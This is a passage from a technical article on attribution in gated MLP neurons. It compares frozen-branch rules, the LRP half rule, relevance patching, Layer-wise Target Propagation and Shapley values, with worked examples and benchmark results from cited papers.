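In a single neuron, the double count wouldn't matter much, because with the secant slope the total is always 2h and one could divide every share by 2. This correction doesn't work in a deep model, where different paths from a source to the output can pass through different numbers of gated layers. Arora and colleagues note that a path's attribution doubles every time it goes through a gated MLP. A path through k gated layers is therefore inflated by a factor of 2^k, while a path that stays in the residual stream isn't inflated at all.

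Suppose a logit of 10 has two parts. The token embedding contributes 5 directly through the residual stream, and the other 5 comes from a chain of three gated neurons. The first neuron reads the embedding, and each later neuron reads only the one before it. All sigmoids and normalisation scales are frozen. Doubling the embedding would multiply the first neuron's activation by 4, the second's by 16 and the third's by 256, or 2⁸. The chain therefore has degree 8, and by Euler's theorem its credit is 8 × 5 = 40. The direct path has degree 1, so its credit is 5. The credits total 45 for a logit of 10, and the chain's share rises from 50% to 89%.

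Dividing everything by 4.5 would make the total correct but leave the chain's share at 89%. Fixing the proportions requires correcting the credit at each product, as the half rule does.

Real neurons read from many layers at once, so the inputs to a neuron's two branches can have passed through different numbers of products. Suppose the upper of two neurons takes its gate input directly from the embedding and its linear input from the lower neuron, whose only input is also the embedding. Let h be the upper neuron's activation. Gradient times input gives a credit of h to the route through the upper neuron's gate branch, which passes one product. It also gives h to each of the two routes through the linear branch, which pass two products, so the total is 3h. Halving the credit at each product would give h/2 to the gate route and h/4 to each of the other two, which adds up to h. Gradient times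 input therefore inflates credit by a factor of 2 on the shorter route and 4 on the longer ones, even though all three end at the same neuron.

If attention patterns are frozen, attention heads are linear, so only the MLPs double the credit. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 MLPs, so credit on a route through all of them would be inflated by a factor of 2³², or about 4.3 billion. The credit on such a long route may be tiny to begin with, but the inflation still moves deep routes up the ranking relative to shallow ones.

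With the tangent slope, the factor at each neuron is 2 + g(1 − σ(g)) instead of 2, so it varies with the prompt. If three neurons in a chain all have a gate reading of 2, the chain's credit is inflated by a factor of 11.2 instead of 8. If one of the three has a gate reading of −3, its factor is −0.86 and the credit for the entire chain changes sign.

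## Freezing one branch

Gradient times input credits each source once through the gate branch and again through the linear branch. With the secant slope, the credit through each branch adds up to h, for a total of 2h. The simplest way to restore conservation is to freeze one branch, as with the normalisation scale, so that all the credit flows through the other.

### Two rules for one neuron

Freezing the gate branch makes a constant, so h = a × u is linear in the sources. Source i gets

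a × u_i

These shares show which sources supplied the content, given how far the neuron was open. They add up to a × u = h. The slope of SiLU doesn't matter because the activation function is inside the frozen branch, so the rule works equally well for GeGLU, ReGLU and the original GLU.

Freezing the linear branch makes u constant instead. With the secant slope, source i gets

u × σ(g) × g_i

These shares show which sources opened the gate, given the content. They add up to h only with the secant slope. With the tangent slope, they total 6.54 for the worked neuron instead of 5.285.

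The table shows both rules on the worked neuron, along with the drop in h when a source is missing from both readings.

| Source | Share with the gate frozen | Share with the linear branch frozen | Drop in h without the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.76 | 7.93 | 5.82 |
| B | 3.52 | −2.64 | 2.43 |

With the gate frozen, B gets twice as much as A because it adds twice as much to the linear reading. With the linear branch frozen, A gets 1.5 times the whole activation and B's share is negative. Removing each source in turn ranks A first and gives both a positive effect, so freezing the gate gets the ranking wrong and freezing the linear branch gets B's sign wrong.

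The frozen-gate shares exactly match the results of a narrower experiment, removing a contribution from the linear reading alone. Removing B this way lowers h from 5.285 to 1.76, and the drop of 3.52 is B's share. The frozen-linear shares only approximate the effect of removing a contribution from the gate reading alone, because SiLU is curved. Removing A from the gate reading lowers h by 6.09, while its share is 7.93. Removing B raises h by 3.29, while its share of −2.64 predicts a rise of 2.64.

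Either rule also stops credit from doubling at every layer. Freezing all the gate branches, attention patterns and normalisation scales makes each MLP a fixed linear map and the whole model linear in its token embeddings, so paths are chains again instead of trees. In the earlier example of a logit of 10, the chain of three gated neurons now gets the same credit as the direct path, 5 instead of 40.

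### Sources that feed only the gate

The rules' results differ most when each source feeds a different branch. Suppose A adds 2 to the gate reading only, and B adds 3 to the linear reading only. The readings are still 2 and 3, so h is still 5.285.

Freezing the gate assigns all 5.285 to B and none to A, and freezing the linear branch does the reverse. But removing either source would reduce h to zero, because SiLU(0) = 0. Each rule therefore gives no credit to a source that is necessary for a nonzero h.

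This matters more for the frozen-gate rule, because researchers have argued for using it as the default. Under that rule, a source that affects a neuron only through its gate has no edge to that neuron in a circuit graph, however much the neuron depends on that source.

### The precedent of frozen attention patterns

One argument for freezing the gate is that researchers already do something similar in attention. An attention head's output at a position is a sum of value vectors from the positions it attends to, weighted by the attention pattern, so each term is a product of a weight and a value. Freezing the pattern gives all the credit to the values.

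Ameisen and colleagues defend this as dividing the work into two steps. Researchers first explain the model's behaviour given the attention patterns, then separately study why the heads attended where they did. The same plan would work for a gated neuron: a researcher could first trace the content with the gates frozen, then explain any interesting gate by attributing its reading g, which is linear in the sources. In the worked neuron, A adds 3 to that reading and B subtracts 1.

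One of Ameisen and colleagues' examples shows what is missed by stopping after the first step. They gave a small 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In their graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" have strong paths to the output, but "National" has almost no influence on it. They suspect that "National" contributes mainly by changing where the heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

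The analogy between a gate and an attention pattern is also loose. Attention weights are never negative and add up to 1 across positions, so a head's output is a weighted average of the values, but a gate branch has no such constraint. Each attention weight also multiplies a whole value vector, which leaves plenty of content to trace after freezing, whereas a gate multiplies a single number. A head's query comes from the current position and its values come from the positions it attends to, so control and content come partly from different places. In a gated MLP, both branches take the same input vector, and most sources can affect both.

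A researcher can freeze attention patterns without freezing gates. Arora and colleagues freeze the attention patterns in their replacement model, but inside the gated MLP they freeze only the sigmoid and divide the credit between the two branches.

### The rule for LSTM gates

The frozen-gate rule has a precedent in long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. Sigmoid gates multiply the signals that enter each cell, stay in it and leave it.

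Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, extended layer-wise relevance propagation to these products by giving the signal all the credit and the gate none. They argued that the gate has already scaled the signal in the forward pass. If the gate is nearly closed, the product is close to zero and receives little credit from the neurons above. The gate's value therefore still affects how much credit the signal gets. The same is true in a SwiGLU neuron, where the frozen-gate share a × u_i contains the gate branch as a factor.

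Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, call this rule "signal-take-all" and add two justifications. The first is that the LSTM's designers meant the gates to control the flow of information, not to carry it. The second uses a Taylor expansion around the nearest point where the product is zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the product is zero only when the signal is zero. The nearest such point therefore has the same gate value as the actual input, and the expansion gives the gate no credit.

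A companion paper, *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019), compared this rule with three other ways of splitting the credit: equally, in proportion to the values of the gate and the signal, and in proportion to their absolute values. It also tested other methods, including gradient times input.

They first trained tiny LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, to add or subtract two marked numbers in a sequence. The correct attribution is known for these tasks. Each marked number's credit should rise or fall in line with its value, and the other items should get none. For each task, they trained 50 networks and measured the correlation between credit and value on 2,500 test sequences.

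They then used a larger LSTM that sorts film reviews into five levels of sentiment. They took sentences the model had classified correctly, deleted up to three words in order of credit, and measured how much accuracy fell. On their scale, deleting random words scores 0, and deleting words in order of how much the predicted probability changes when each one is blanked out scores 100.

| Rule | Addition: correlation for each number (%) | Subtraction: correlation for each number (%) | Word deletion |
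|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal result | 100, 100 | 100, −100 | about 100 |
| Signal takes all | 100.0, 100.0 | 98.5, −99.3 | 97 |
| Equal split | 29.0, 51.5 | 7.7, −28.9 | −3 |
| Proportional to value | 0.8, 10.1 | 3.1, −8.4 | 15 |
| Proportional to absolute value | 7.0, 12.4 | 1.2, −23.0 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 100.0, 100.0 | 97.9, −98.8 | 66 |

Giving the signal all the credit was clearly the best of the four splits. It also placed over 99% of the credit on the two marked numbers in both arithmetic tasks, while the equal split placed 54% there for addition and 42% for subtraction. Gradient times input did well on arithmetic even though it allows credit through the gates. Its shares nearly added up to the prediction, which suggests that the gates received little credit.

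Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement*, adopted the signal-take-all rule because earlier work suggested that relevance propagation does poorly on LSTMs when the gates receive relevance. According to Arras and colleagues, the rule was among the best methods in that paper's test on subject–verb agreement. This result supports the rule as a practical choice, but the paper did not make a new comparison of ways to split a product.

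The arithmetic results depend on the networks being small. Each had only 17 trainable parameters, and Arras and colleagues found that their rule's results got worse when they added memory cells. They suspect that the gates in larger networks also carry information, by storing the numbers' values.

Another of their experiments contains a real case of a source that acts only through a gate. In a simple game, the coins an agent collects count only after it has picked up a moneybag. They trained an LSTM to predict the final reward from the sequence of events, then traced its prediction back to those events. The network had learned to store whether the agent had the moneybag and to use this to open the input gate of a coin counter. When all the credit went to the signal, the moneybag got none. The equal and proportional splits both gave it credit, though a small amount of credit got stuck inside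 the network.

### Control and content in gated neurons

The LSTM argument depends on the gate being a sigmoid. A sigmoid's output is between 0 and 1, so it only sets the fraction of a signal that gets through. SiLU has no upper limit, so in a SwiGLU neuron a gate reading of 10 multiplies the linear reading by about 10, and a gate reading of 20 multiplies it by about 20. The gate branch therefore contributes to the size of the activation in much the same way as the linear branch does.

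The activation can be written as σ(g) × g × u, where only σ(g) resembles an LSTM gate. Both g and u are unbounded linear functions of the same input. Applied strictly, the LSTM rule would freeze the sigmoid and leave the product g × u, without determining how to divide the credit between them. The LSTM rule is therefore a better argument for the identity rule than for freezing the whole gate branch.

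The Taylor argument fails for a similar reason. A SwiGLU neuron's activation is zero if either reading is zero. In the worked neuron, the readings are g = 2 and u = 3, so the nearest zero is at g = 0. Expanding around that point gives all the first-order credit to the gate branch, the opposite of what happens in an LSTM. The expansion is also inexact, since its first-order credit is only 3 of the neuron's activation of 5.285. Expanding around u = 0 gives the frozen-gate rule exactly, but that point is farther away.

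Swapping the two readings of the worked neuron shows how arbitrary the labels can be. The activation rises only 8%, but with the gate frozen, A's share goes from 1.76 to 8.57 and B's from 3.52 to −2.86. In a bilinear neuron, the swap would change the shares without changing the activation. SwiGLU neurons behave almost the same way when both readings are large and positive.

The branches are still asymmetric. SiLU can't go below −0.28, so a neuron with a large activation almost always has a positive gate reading, and the linear branch then sets the activation's sign. A gated neuron can therefore either add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it, depending on the context, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. This supports treating the linear branch as content.

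A neuron in Google's Gemma 2B is a good example. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied how the model chooses between singular and plural verbs. They found that one attention head in layer 13 writes the subject's number along a single direction, which neuron 2069 in the same layer reads through its linear branch. The head's contribution to the linear reading is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. A positive activation of the neuron promotes words such as "are" and "were", and a negative one promotes words such as "is" and "has". Freezing the gate would correctly show that the head supplies the information that determines which verb form this neuron promotes.

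Neuron 1138 in layer 17 of the same model uses the subject's number differently, to control whether it is active. The same head raises the neuron's gate reading for plural subjects and lowers it for singular ones, so the neuron is active only when the subject is plural. The head also makes the linear reading more negative for plural subjects, and the resulting negative activation promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English. Freezing the gate would still credit the head for its effect on the linear reading, but not for turning the neuron on.

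Gerstner and Schütze looked for such patterns on a larger scale by comparing the weights of every MLP neuron in 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral and Qwen. In most neurons, the gate and up weights are nearly perpendicular, so the two branches read different directions. They then compared both with the neuron's output weights, its column of the down projection.

One common kind of neuron, which they call conditional enrichment, has output weights similar to its up weights but not to its gate weights. In their hypothetical example, the gate detects whether a verb should come next, and the linear branch measures how strongly the model is predicting "review". If a verb is expected, the neuron strengthens whatever the linear branch measured. This fits the frozen-gate rule, which treats the gate as a condition and the linear branch as the content. At least a fifth of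 the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B are of this kind, most commonly in the early-middle layers.

A rarer kind, the proportional change neuron, reverses these roles. Its output weights resemble its gate weights, so the gate reads "review" and the neuron writes "review". The linear branch detects whether a verb is expected, which determines how much "review" the neuron adds or subtracts. Freezing the gate here would credit the sources that signalled a verb but give those that supplied "review" no credit through the gate.

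In about three quarters of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, the output weights don't clearly resemble either set of input weights, so the comparison can't identify which branch carries the content. The proportions also depend on the threshold Gerstner and Schütze chose, a cosine similarity of 0.5.

Sometimes both branches test for the same thing. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, and it can happen even if the gate and up weights are perpendicular. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron that uses one as its gate weights and the other as its up weights responds positively mainly when both coordinates are positive, so it detects (1, 1) more precisely than either branch could alone. One neuron in OLMo-7B checks for the word "well" in this way, and its strongest activation was on "Oh" where "Oh, well" made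 sense. Calling one of these checks control and the other content would be arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze chose their example neurons partly because they were easy to interpret, so it's hard to know how common double checking is.

The gate can also affect the sign of a neuron's output. One OLMo-7B neuron promotes "again" when both readings are negative. If the linear reading stays negative but the gate reading becomes positive, the neuron suppresses "again", and the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The sources that make the gate reading slightly negative therefore help reverse the sign of the neuron's output, but the frozen-gate rule assigns them no credit for this.

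These activations aren't negligible. Gerstner and Schütze recorded values of up to 1.58 when both readings were negative, compared with a maximum of 3.48 when both were positive. SiLU never goes below −0.28, so an activation of 1.58 requires a linear reading below −5.6, which means that even a gate that looks almost closed can let a large linear reading through with its sign reversed.

### Keeping both scores

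Since neither branch reliably carries the content, a researcher can calculate both sets of shares and report them separately. This takes little computation for a single neuron and preserves the whole pair table. As long as h isn't zero, the term "i gates j" equals source i's share with the linear branch frozen, times source j's share with the gate frozen, divided by h. For "A gates B" in the worked neuron, this is 7.93 × 3.52 / 5.285, or 5.28, which matches the table. Any weighted average of the two sets also conserves the total, but the table can't be recovered from the average alone.

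Keeping the scores separate becomes harder over several layers. A path can enter each gated neuron through either branch, so a path through 10 gated neurons has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. With the secant slope, gradient times input adds all of these versions together, which produces its factor of 2 per gated layer. Freezing every gate keeps only the version that always uses the linear branch.

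## Splitting credit in a fixed ratio

Freezing one branch gives all the credit to the sources of the other. A researcher can instead send a fixed fraction of the credit through each branch. Any two fractions that add up to 1 conserve the total, and the usual choice is one half each. This half rule, like the identity rule, comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

### Relevance propagation through a product

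LRP treats the value to be explained, such as a logit, as an amount of relevance and passes it backward, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) traces the method to image classifiers, where it scored individual pixels, and uses it to score a transformer's attention heads. For this purpose, the backward pass stops at the layer of interest instead of continuing to the input.

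For a weighted sum, LRP divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributes. In the worked neuron, the gate reading of 2 is the sum of 3 from A and −1 from B, so A receives 3/2 of the relevance at the gate reading and B receives −1/2 of it. Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a sum close to zero. As You and colleagues point out, these scores equal the effect of removing each input in a purely linear network.

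A product has no such proportions, because neither factor supplies a part of it. The half rule gives each factor half of the product's relevance, whatever the factors' values. For the worked neuron:

1. The activation of 5.285 splits into 2.64 for the gate branch and 2.64 for the linear branch.
2. The identity rule passes the gate branch's 2.64 through SiLU unchanged. A gets 3/2 of it, or 3.96, and B gets −1/2 of it, or −1.32.
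3. A supplies one third of the linear reading and gets 0.88. B supplies two thirds and gets 1.76.
4. The totals are 4.84 for A and 0.44 for B.

| Rule | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate branch frozen | 1.76 | 3.52 | 5.285 |
| Linear branch frozen | 7.93 | −2.64 | 5.285 |
| Half rule | 4.84 | 0.44 | 5.285 |
| Drop in h without the source | 5.82 | 2.43 | 8.25 |

The half rule gives each source the average of its two frozen-branch scores. This is also half the source's gradient-times-input score with the secant slope (9.69 and 0.88 for the two sources). In the pair table, the rule assigns each source the entry in which it gates itself, plus half of the remaining 4.40.

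Here the half rule ranks A first and gives both sources the right sign, while each frozen-branch rule gets either the ranking or a sign wrong. The half rule still gives B much less than the effect of removing B. It also doesn't fix the sign error in the modified neuron with a gate reading of −2, where halving the secant shares gives A 0.42 and B −1.13, although A's presence lowers the activation.

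The rule also handles sources that feed different branches. When A supplies only the gate reading of 2 and B supplies only the linear reading of 3, each gets a credit of 2.64, whereas freezing a branch gives no credit to the source that feeds it.

In code, the rule takes one line:

`h = 0.5 * (a * u) + 0.5 * (a * u).detach()`

The `detach()` call makes the gradient computation treat the second copy as a constant. The forward pass still produces h, but only half of the gradient flows back. If the program also detaches the sigmoid and the normalisation scale, ordinary gradient times input on the modified model gives the half rule's scores. This version never divides by the gate reading, so it needs no small constant at this step.

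Each gated layer applies a factor of one half, so a path through k gated layers gets a factor of 1/2ᵏ, which cancels the inflation of 2ᵏ. In the earlier example of a logit of 10, the direct path and the chain of three gated neurons therefore get 5 each.

### Equal splits in attention and gates

Arras and colleagues tested an equal split on LSTM gates in 2019. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treated a transformer's attention weights as constants, so all the relevance went to the values. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues objected in *AttnLRP* (2024) that this leaves the non-linear part of attention unexplained. They applied the equal split to both products in attention, queries times keys and attention weights times values, so that relevance passes through both factors of each product.

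Achtibat and colleagues split relevance equally between the two factors of a product, which *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls the uniform rule. If z_a × z_b = z_j, then R_a = R_b = 0.5 × R_j, where R is relevance. Achtibat and colleagues derive their rules from first-order Taylor expansions and relate one of them to Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result.

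*AttnLRP* reports better results than earlier methods on Llama 2, Mixtral, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. But the method also propagates relevance through the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, so we can't credit the improvement to the equal split alone.

You et al. found more mixed results in BERT, an older language model, on two sentiment tasks. AttnLRP did better on tests that delete or insert tokens in order of their scores, but the scores from freezing the attention weights more closely matched the effect of removing each token. Freezing helped most in the middle and late layers, while propagating through both factors could be better in the early ones. Freezing the weights also bypasses the softmax, which they suspect adds its own error.

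*MambaLRP* applies the half rule to Mamba's SiLU gate, which multiplies the output of a recurrent component. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues considered freezing one of the two factors, but preferred the half rule because it better preserves the direction of the gradient. Halving every source's credit keeps the ratios between sources the same, whereas freezing a factor changes them.

They compared the two on the same masking tests as their other corrections:

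| Treatment of the gate's product | Film reviews | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Half rule | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| No correction for double counting | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate frozen | 1.577 | 3.592 |

Freezing the gate restores conservation at the product, but it performed worse than leaving the double count in place. Conservation alone therefore can't explain the half rule's advantage here.

The result is also the opposite of what Arras and colleagues found for LSTMs, where giving all the credit to the signal did far better than an equal split. One plausible reason is that the SiLU gate in Mamba and SwiGLU has no upper limit, while an LSTM's sigmoid gate does. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test freezing the other factor, because that would cut off the component designed to carry information over long distances.

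### Relevance patching

LRP explains a value on one prompt, while circuit researchers often want to know what would change if a component took its value from another prompt. *RelP*, short for relevance patching, adapts LRP to this purpose. It keeps the form of attribution patching but replaces the gradient:

1. Run the model on the original prompt. Save the activation of every component, and compute a metric L from the output, such as the difference between two logits.
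2. Run the model on the second prompt and save the same components' activations.
3. Run one backward pass from L on the original prompt, using LRP's rules. The attention weights and the normalisation scale are constants, SiLU and GELU follow the identity rule, and gated products follow the half rule. Linear layers can keep their ordinary gradient. This pass gives each component e a propagation coefficient ρ(e).
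4. Multiply the change in each component's activation by its coefficient, (e_second − e_original) · ρ(e), and average over prompt pairs.

If the component is a vector, the product in the last step is a dot product. The method requires two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. In tests by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, RelP agreed more closely with activation patching than attribution patching did.

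For the worked neuron, with h itself as the metric, the coefficient is 0.5 × 3 × 0.881 = 1.32 for the gate reading and 0.5 × 1.762 = 0.88 for the linear reading. If A contributes nothing on the second prompt and B is unchanged, RelP predicts a change of −3 × 1.32 − 1 × 0.88 = −4.84. Attribution patching, which uses the true gradient, predicts −11.58. The actual change is −5.82. RelP is closer here because A disappears completely. For a very small change in A, the true gradient would be nearly exact and RelP's coefficients would be too small.

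### Unequal weights

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) make the ratio between the branches adjustable. They developed the method for SwiGLU transformers. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Dual Path Attribution*.

The method starts with the target token's unembedding vector, the direction in the residual stream that raises that token's logit. A backward pass turns this vector into an "effective target" at every earlier point in the stream. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the effective target at that point, so one backward pass is enough to score every head and neuron.

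At each gated neuron, let λ be the dot product of the effective target with the neuron's output weights. With the normalisation scale frozen, the neuron passes back the sum of two vectors:

linear branch: μ_up × a × λ × w_u

gate branch: μ_gate × σ(g) × u × λ × w_g

The weights μ_up and μ_gate add up to 1. The gate formula comes from the paper's appendix, because the main text omits the factor u, which conservation requires. Without u, the unweighted gate contributions in the worked neuron would add up to 1.76, the value of the gate branch, instead of 5.285.

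Writing p for μ_up, the share of source i in the activation is

p × a × u_i + (1 − p) × u × σ(g) × g_i

This is a weighted average of the two frozen-branch scores. Setting p to 1 freezes the gate branch, setting it to 0 freezes the linear branch, and setting it to 0.5 gives the half rule. In the worked neuron, the choice of p changes both the ranking and the signs:

| Weight on the linear branch (p) | A | B |
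|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.93 | −2.64 |
| 20% | 6.69 | −1.41 |
| 50% | 4.84 | 0.44 |
| 70% | 3.61 | 1.67 |
| 100% | 1.76 | 3.52 |

B's share is negative whenever p is below 43%, and A ranks first until p reaches 86%.

Attention gets three weights, for the query, key and value paths, which also add up to 1. By default, Jantsch and colleagues give half the credit to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. They also give each MLP branch half by default, so the MLP's gated neurons follow the half rule.

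### How the default performed

Jantsch and colleagues tested token scores by setting the highest-scoring tokens' embeddings to zero and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer fell. They then did the opposite, keeping only the highest-scoring tokens. Each test gives an area under a curve as the number of tokens varies, and the total score is the second area minus the first. Higher is better. The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were:

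| Method | Factual completion | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention weights, average | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

The lead was large on film reviews, where the evidence for the answer is spread over many words. On reading comprehension, averaging the attention weights did almost as well.

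They ran the same kind of test on attention heads and MLP neurons. On factual completion, the method scored 123.50, compared with 81.39 for attribution patching and 92.77 for simply ranking attention heads by activation size. Scores can exceed 100 because removing components that oppose the correct answer can raise its probability above the original level.

The second task for components was indirect object identification (IOI), where the model has to name the person who receives something. The simple ranking of heads scored highest at 92.92, compared with 86.87 for the method and 84.39 for attribution patching. The ranking also scored higher than the method on IOI in Qwen3 4B, 82.45 to 54.91, but the method scored clearly higher in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 32B.

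Jantsch and colleagues separately compared the method's scores for all 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B with exact activation patching on IOI. The correlation was 0.80, and the two top-20 lists shared 14 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39. They attribute this to the roughly 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise.

The method is also faster than activation patching, taking 129 seconds rather than 5,371 on the reading comprehension data with Llama 3.1 8B.

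This provides little evidence about the ratio between the branches, because the method also differs from its competitors in how it treats attention, normalisation and SiLU. The comparison also left out AttnLRP and RelP, the methods most similar to it. Conservation at the product doesn't guarantee conservation over the whole model, and the method's softmax rule loses some credit in each layer. On factual completion, the paper reports an average normalised residual of 0.73 at the input, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. Exact conservation would give 0.

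### Varying the ratio

To test the ratio, Jantsch and colleagues varied p between 0 and 1. In their main experiment, on factual completion, p was the weight on all "content" paths (the values in attention and the linear branch in the MLPs). The rest went to the "control" paths (queries, keys and gates). Token scores were best with 50–70% on content, and component scores with about 20%. They chose 50% as a compromise.

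This experiment changes attention and the MLPs together, so it can't tell which of them prefers control. In an appendix, they vary only the MLP weights, keeping attention at its default:

| Weight on the linear branch | Film reviews (token scores) | IOI (component scores) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.42 | 144.35 |
| 10% | not reported | 153.37 |
| 20% | 38.06 | 148.56 |
| 30% | not reported | 132.52 |
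| 40% | 38.88 | not reported |
| 50% | 38.26 | 87.74 |
| 60% | 36.93 | not reported |
| 70% | not reported | 56.83 |
| 90% | 29.56 | not reported |
| 100% | 26.15 | 45.04 |

For tokens, any weight between 20% and 60% gave nearly the same result. The small differences in this range mean little, because Jantsch and colleagues ran each experiment only once and don't explain why the same default scored 30.17 in the main comparison and 38.26 here.

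For components, the method scored best with only 10% of the weight on the linear branch, and the default ratio scored 43% lower. At 10%, the method would have easily beaten the simple head ranking that won on IOI.

When only the attention weights varied, the IOI score was highest with 50% on the values and fell to 54.07 with 0%. When attention and the MLPs changed together, the best weight on content was 30%. The preference for control on this task therefore comes from the gated MLPs, and the combined experiment understates its strength there.

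Freezing the gate gave the worst score in both columns of the table. This agrees with the Mamba result and is evidence against using the frozen-gate rule by default. Freezing the linear branch instead did fairly well on film reviews and beat the half rule by 57 points on IOI.

There are reasons not to adopt 10% as a new standard. The component result comes from one task and one model, and the best ratio was chosen on the same task used to evaluate it, which makes it look better than it would on other tasks. The test also rewards a method for leaving out components that oppose the correct answer. A ratio can therefore score well by ranking the helpful components first, even if it poorly estimates how much each one contributes.

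Jantsch and colleagues defend 50% as a default that works across tasks. For tokens, a 50% split scores close to the best ratio, and for components it avoids the very low scores at the frozen-gate end of the range. They acknowledge that other ratios do substantially better for components, and suggest adapting the weights to the task.

### Is the equal split a convention?

Conservation can't justify the equal split, because any two weights that add up to 1 conserve the total. The credit through each branch alone adds up to h before weighting, so weights of p and 1 − p give p × h + (1 − p) × h = h. In the worked neuron, even p = 2 conserves the total, giving A −4.40 and B 9.69. Jantsch and colleagues cite conservation as their first reason for choosing the weights. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that many decompositions conserve the total, and say that a faithful one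 must also approximate the original function as closely as possible.

A better argument for one half is symmetry. In a bilinear neuron, swapping the two weight vectors leaves the function unchanged, so the sources' shares shouldn't change either. Among fixed ratios, only an equal split guarantees this. SwiGLU isn't exactly symmetric, but swapping the worked neuron's readings changes the shares only slightly under the half rule. A's share rises from 4.84 to 5.24 and B's from 0.44 to 0.48, in line with the 8% rise in the activation. The same swap changes the frozen-gate shares drastically.

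One half is also the only weight that always keeps the shares proportional to gradient times input computed with the sigmoid frozen, the property Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wanted to preserve. For a product of two factors, equal division also agrees with the Shapley value.

These arguments depend on what counts as a factor. In You and colleagues' example of 2 × 3 × 4, splitting credit equally at each multiplication gives the three numbers credits of 6, 6 and 12 if the program computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). You and colleagues also trained small attention models without a softmax on images of digits, and found that two groupings of the same computation produced scores that were not fully correlated.

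A SwiGLU neuron is also a product of three factors, σ(g) × g × u. If the sigmoid receives credit and passes it back to the gate reading, the split depends on how the factors are grouped. Grouping them as (σ(g) × g) × u gives the gate side half the credit. Grouping them as σ(g) × (g × u) gives half to the sigmoid and a quarter to g, so the gate side gets 75%. In the worked neuron, A's share would then be 6.39 and B's −1.10. Freezing the sigmoid removes the ambiguity because only g and u can receive credit, but the equal split doesn't justify that choice.

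Symmetry also gives little information about what a particular neuron does. The half rule treats Gerstner and Schütze's conditional enrichment and proportional change neurons alike, although the two branches swap roles between them. Any other ratio applied to the whole model does the same, including the 10% that worked best on IOI. Conservation would still hold with a different ratio for every neuron, as long as each neuron's two weights add up to 1.

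## Shapley values and integrated gradients

The half rule uses one of the many ratios that conserve the total. Shapley values and integrated gradients are instead derived from a list of properties that a fair division should have. Both give the half rule for a gated neuron with a frozen sigmoid and a baseline of zero, but they don't when SiLU is left intact.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. A game is a set of players and a function v that gives a value v(S) to every group S of players, called a coalition. Add the players one at a time in a random order, and record how much the value rises when player i joins. Player i's Shapley value is the average rise over all orders. For n players,

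φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every coalition S without player i, and the fraction in brackets is the proportion of orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i.

*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) restates Shapley's theorem that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency, which is the same as conservation, requires the shares to add up to the value of the full group. Symmetry gives equal shares to two players who add the same amount to every coalition. The dummy axiom gives nothing to a player who never adds anything. Additivity requires each player's share in the sum of two games to equal the sum of their shares in the two games.

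The uniqueness theorem is about games, so applying it to a neuron requires deciding what the players are and what happens when one is absent. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that researchers have made these decisions in so many ways, with such different results, that the theorem no longer identifies a single attribution method.

### Two games in one neuron

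In the first game, the players are the two branches, and an absent branch's reading is set to zero. Since SiLU(0) = 0, either reading alone produces an activation of zero, while the two together produce 5.285. The branch added second is therefore credited with the whole activation, and averaging over the two orders gives each branch 2.64. Each branch's share is then divided among its sources in proportion, which gives the half rule's scores of 4.84 for A and 0.44 for B.

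In the second game, the players are the sources. Removing A takes away its contributions to both readings at once, so the coalitions have these values:

| Sources present | Gate reading | Linear reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 1 | 2.86 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −0.54 |
| A and B | 2 | 3 | 5.285 |

A adds 2.86 if it comes first and 5.82 if it comes second, for an average of 4.34. B adds −0.54 if it comes first and 2.43 if it comes second, for an average of 0.94.

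So the half rule gives Shapley values for the branch game but not for the source game. The source game is more relevant for tracing circuits because the nodes of a circuit graph are sources. But its number of coalitions doubles with every added source, so for a neuron with hundreds of inputs a researcher would have to sample orders instead of averaging over all of them.

### Integrated gradients

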